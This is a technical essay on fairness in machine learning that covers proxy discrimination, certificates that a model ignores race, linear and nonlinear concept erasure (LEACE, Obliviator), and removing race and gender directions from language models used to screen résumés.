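For example, suppose x always equals g in the population and the model is x − g. The model depends on g, so it has proxy use. Replacing g with x gives x − x, which should still have proxy use by condition 2. But x − x is always 0, and conditions 3 and 4 imply that a constant has no proxy use. Datta and colleagues avoid the contradiction by examining how the program is written, so they can reach different verdicts on two programs that compute the same function.

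One experiment with the method used a decision tree trained on the Adult Census data without sex as an input. The tree's first test, on family relationship (such as "husband" or "wife"), was strongly associated with sex and had a large influence on the output. The repair algorithm replaces parts of a program with constants until no forbidden combination of association and influence remains. Here it replaced a later test on education, which reduced the relationship test's influence enough that the combination was no longer forbidden.

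The method needs the program, data that include g, and a person to judge which proxies are acceptable. For example, joblessness was associated with sex in a Japanese credit dataset, but a lender might have a legitimate reason to consider joblessness. The 2017 implementation handles linear models, trees and rule lists. Datta and colleagues leave deep networks to future work, and their search can miss a proxy made up of many separate parts that each have little influence. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, by Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, adapts the definition to linear regression.

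### When ignoring the input is the right requirement

Some purposes don't call for any of these stronger requirements. One is to guarantee that two people whose records differ only in the specified features get the same answer. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* finds that American legal opinion mostly rejects race as an input to risk scores, even where it would improve predictions, on the principle that the state must treat people as individuals. A certificate that the model ignores race directly addresses that objection.

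Correcting for proxies can create legal problems. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, warn that many algorithmic fairness techniques may be illegal because American courts increasingly bar formal weights for race, regardless of their purpose. *Equal Protection Under Algorithms* argues that its remedies should be lawful because they use race only to estimate the model, never to distinguish between individuals. Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz, whom it quotes, reply that the estimation itself explicitly discriminates by group.

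A certificate of independence on a box also has practical advantages over statistical parity. It doesn't require anyone to collect applicants' race, and it stays valid when the mix of applicants changes, whereas the same network can satisfy statistical parity one month and fail it the next.

The case for relying on a certificate is weakest when the network uses another input as a proxy for the forbidden feature. In *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, Fagan describes a lending algorithm that ignores race but refuses people who attended a particular high school. If the school matters only because it reveals race, a certificate that the algorithm ignores race is correct but irrelevant to the applicants' complaint.

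### Removing a concept from internal representations

Language models and image classifiers have no input column for race to delete, and no single permitted feature to correct. Researchers have therefore tried to remove information about race from the vectors these networks compute internally, an approach called concept erasure.

*LEACE* (2023) gives an exact result for linear predictors. Let h be an internal vector and g a category such as sex. The following statements are equivalent:

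- The average of h is the same in every group.
- Every coordinate of h has zero covariance with every group indicator.
- For every convex loss, no linear predictor of g from h does better than the best constant prediction.

If all groups have the same average h and the loss is convex, a constant prediction does at least as well as any linear predictor. Convexity means that replacing each prediction with the average prediction for that person's group can't increase the expected loss. A linear predictor's average prediction for a group is its prediction at the group's average h, so when those averages are equal, the replacement gives everyone the same prediction.

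The method changes h as little as possible, in mean squared distance, to make the averages equal:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − E[h]).

Here W rescales h so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, P projects onto the directions that covary with g, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. If h has two uncorrelated coordinates and the groups' averages differ only in the first, the method sets the first coordinate to its overall average and leaves the second unchanged. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that the method removes at most one direction for a concept with two values.

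The theorem covers only average loss, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* notes that a linear score can still rank the groups differently. Suppose every woman scores 0, a quarter of the men score 3, and the other men score −1. Both groups average 0, but a random woman outranks a random man 75% of the time. With a threshold of −0.5, the lender approves every woman and a quarter of the men.

Nonlinear predictors can recover even more. Let h1 and h2 each be −1 or 1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and let g be 1 if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The average of h is (0, 0) in both groups, so LEACE changes nothing and no linear predictor beats a constant. Yet

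(ReLU(h1 + h2) + ReLU(−h1 − h2))/2

equals g exactly. Two hidden units in the next layer are enough to recover the concept. *LEACE* suggests that deep networks may not need nonlinear erasure, because they often encode concepts along linear directions. It also describes applying the method at every layer, which leaves later layers less to work with. Neither rules out a case like this one.

### Attempts at nonlinear erasure

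In July 2025, *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* described the nonlinear problem as largely open. One approach is to transform h with a fixed set of nonlinear functions and then apply linear erasure to the result. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain that this prevents prediction only by predictors that are linear in those functions. A predictor that combines them nonlinearly can still predict the concept, as in the example with h1 and h2.

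The Obliviator method trains a network to transform h while minimizing HSIC, a measure of the dependence between the transformed vector and g. HSIC sums the squared covariances between smooth functions of the transformed vector and smooth functions of g. With a suitable choice of functions, it is zero only if the two are independent. The method alternates between reducing this dependence and making information about the permitted task easier to preserve.

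Akbari and colleagues tested the result on short biographies by training a nonlinear network to recover gender from the erased vectors. The genders remained distinguishable within each profession after earlier methods but overlapped after Obliviator, which kept the professions separate. Stronger erasure generally made the vectors less useful for the permitted task, though the loss was smaller for more capable language models.

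This is evidence of erasure rather than a certificate. HSIC is estimated from a finite sample, and the method assumes that any dependence is reasonably smooth. An attacker's failure to recover gender doesn't prove that a better attacker would fail.

Exact guarantees need stronger assumptions. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives how much other information can survive perfect erasure and gives functions that achieve this limit. These functions require a known distribution over a finite set of vectors, which may be hard to estimate from little data. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains an encoder to produce output independent of the concept, and a decoder to reconstruct the original vector from that output and the concept's value. The guarantee against nonlinear predictors holds if training achieves both.

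Even perfect erasure would not prove that a network ignores an input, because a network can use an input and still produce outputs that are statistically independent of it. If h is independent of g across the population, then anything the network computes from h alone is also independent of g. But the decisions of the bank that reverses its rule between white and Black areas are independent of race too, and changing an applicant's area changes every decision.

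### Removing race and gender directions from hiring models

Karvonen and Marks applied a linear method to the résumé tests described earlier, where adding details about a real company had produced racial gaps of up to 11 percentage points in open models. They recorded each model's internal vectors on a separate set of artificial prompts about Black and white, or male and female, people. For each attribute and layer, they took the difference between the two groups' average vectors, divided each coordinate by its standard deviation, and scaled the result to length 1. Call this direction u. They then replaced every internal vector v with

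v − (u·v − m)u,

where m is the midpoint between the two groups' average values of u·v. If those averages are 2 and −1, every vector ends up with a value of 0.5 along u.

They made this change at every token and in every layer of four open models. The gaps in interview rates usually fell below one percentage point and always below 2.5. Setting the value along u to zero instead of m badly damaged the Gemma-3 models in early tests. Using the midpoint m lowered accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small, 0.5 for Gemma-2 27B, 1.1 for Gemma-3 27B and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

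The edit also reduced bias when a proxy for race replaced the name. Karvonen and Marks removed the names from résumés and added membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. Removing the directions sharply reduced this gap, even though they came from prompts that never concerned these colleges. A college can also signal prestige or region, but this result suggests that the models had inferred race from the college and represented it much like race signalled by a name.

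The method is not guaranteed to work on other prompts, and it treats race and gender as having two values each. The published results are average gaps, so an employer would have to compare the edited model's answers on individual pairs of résumés to learn how often a name or college still changes a decision.
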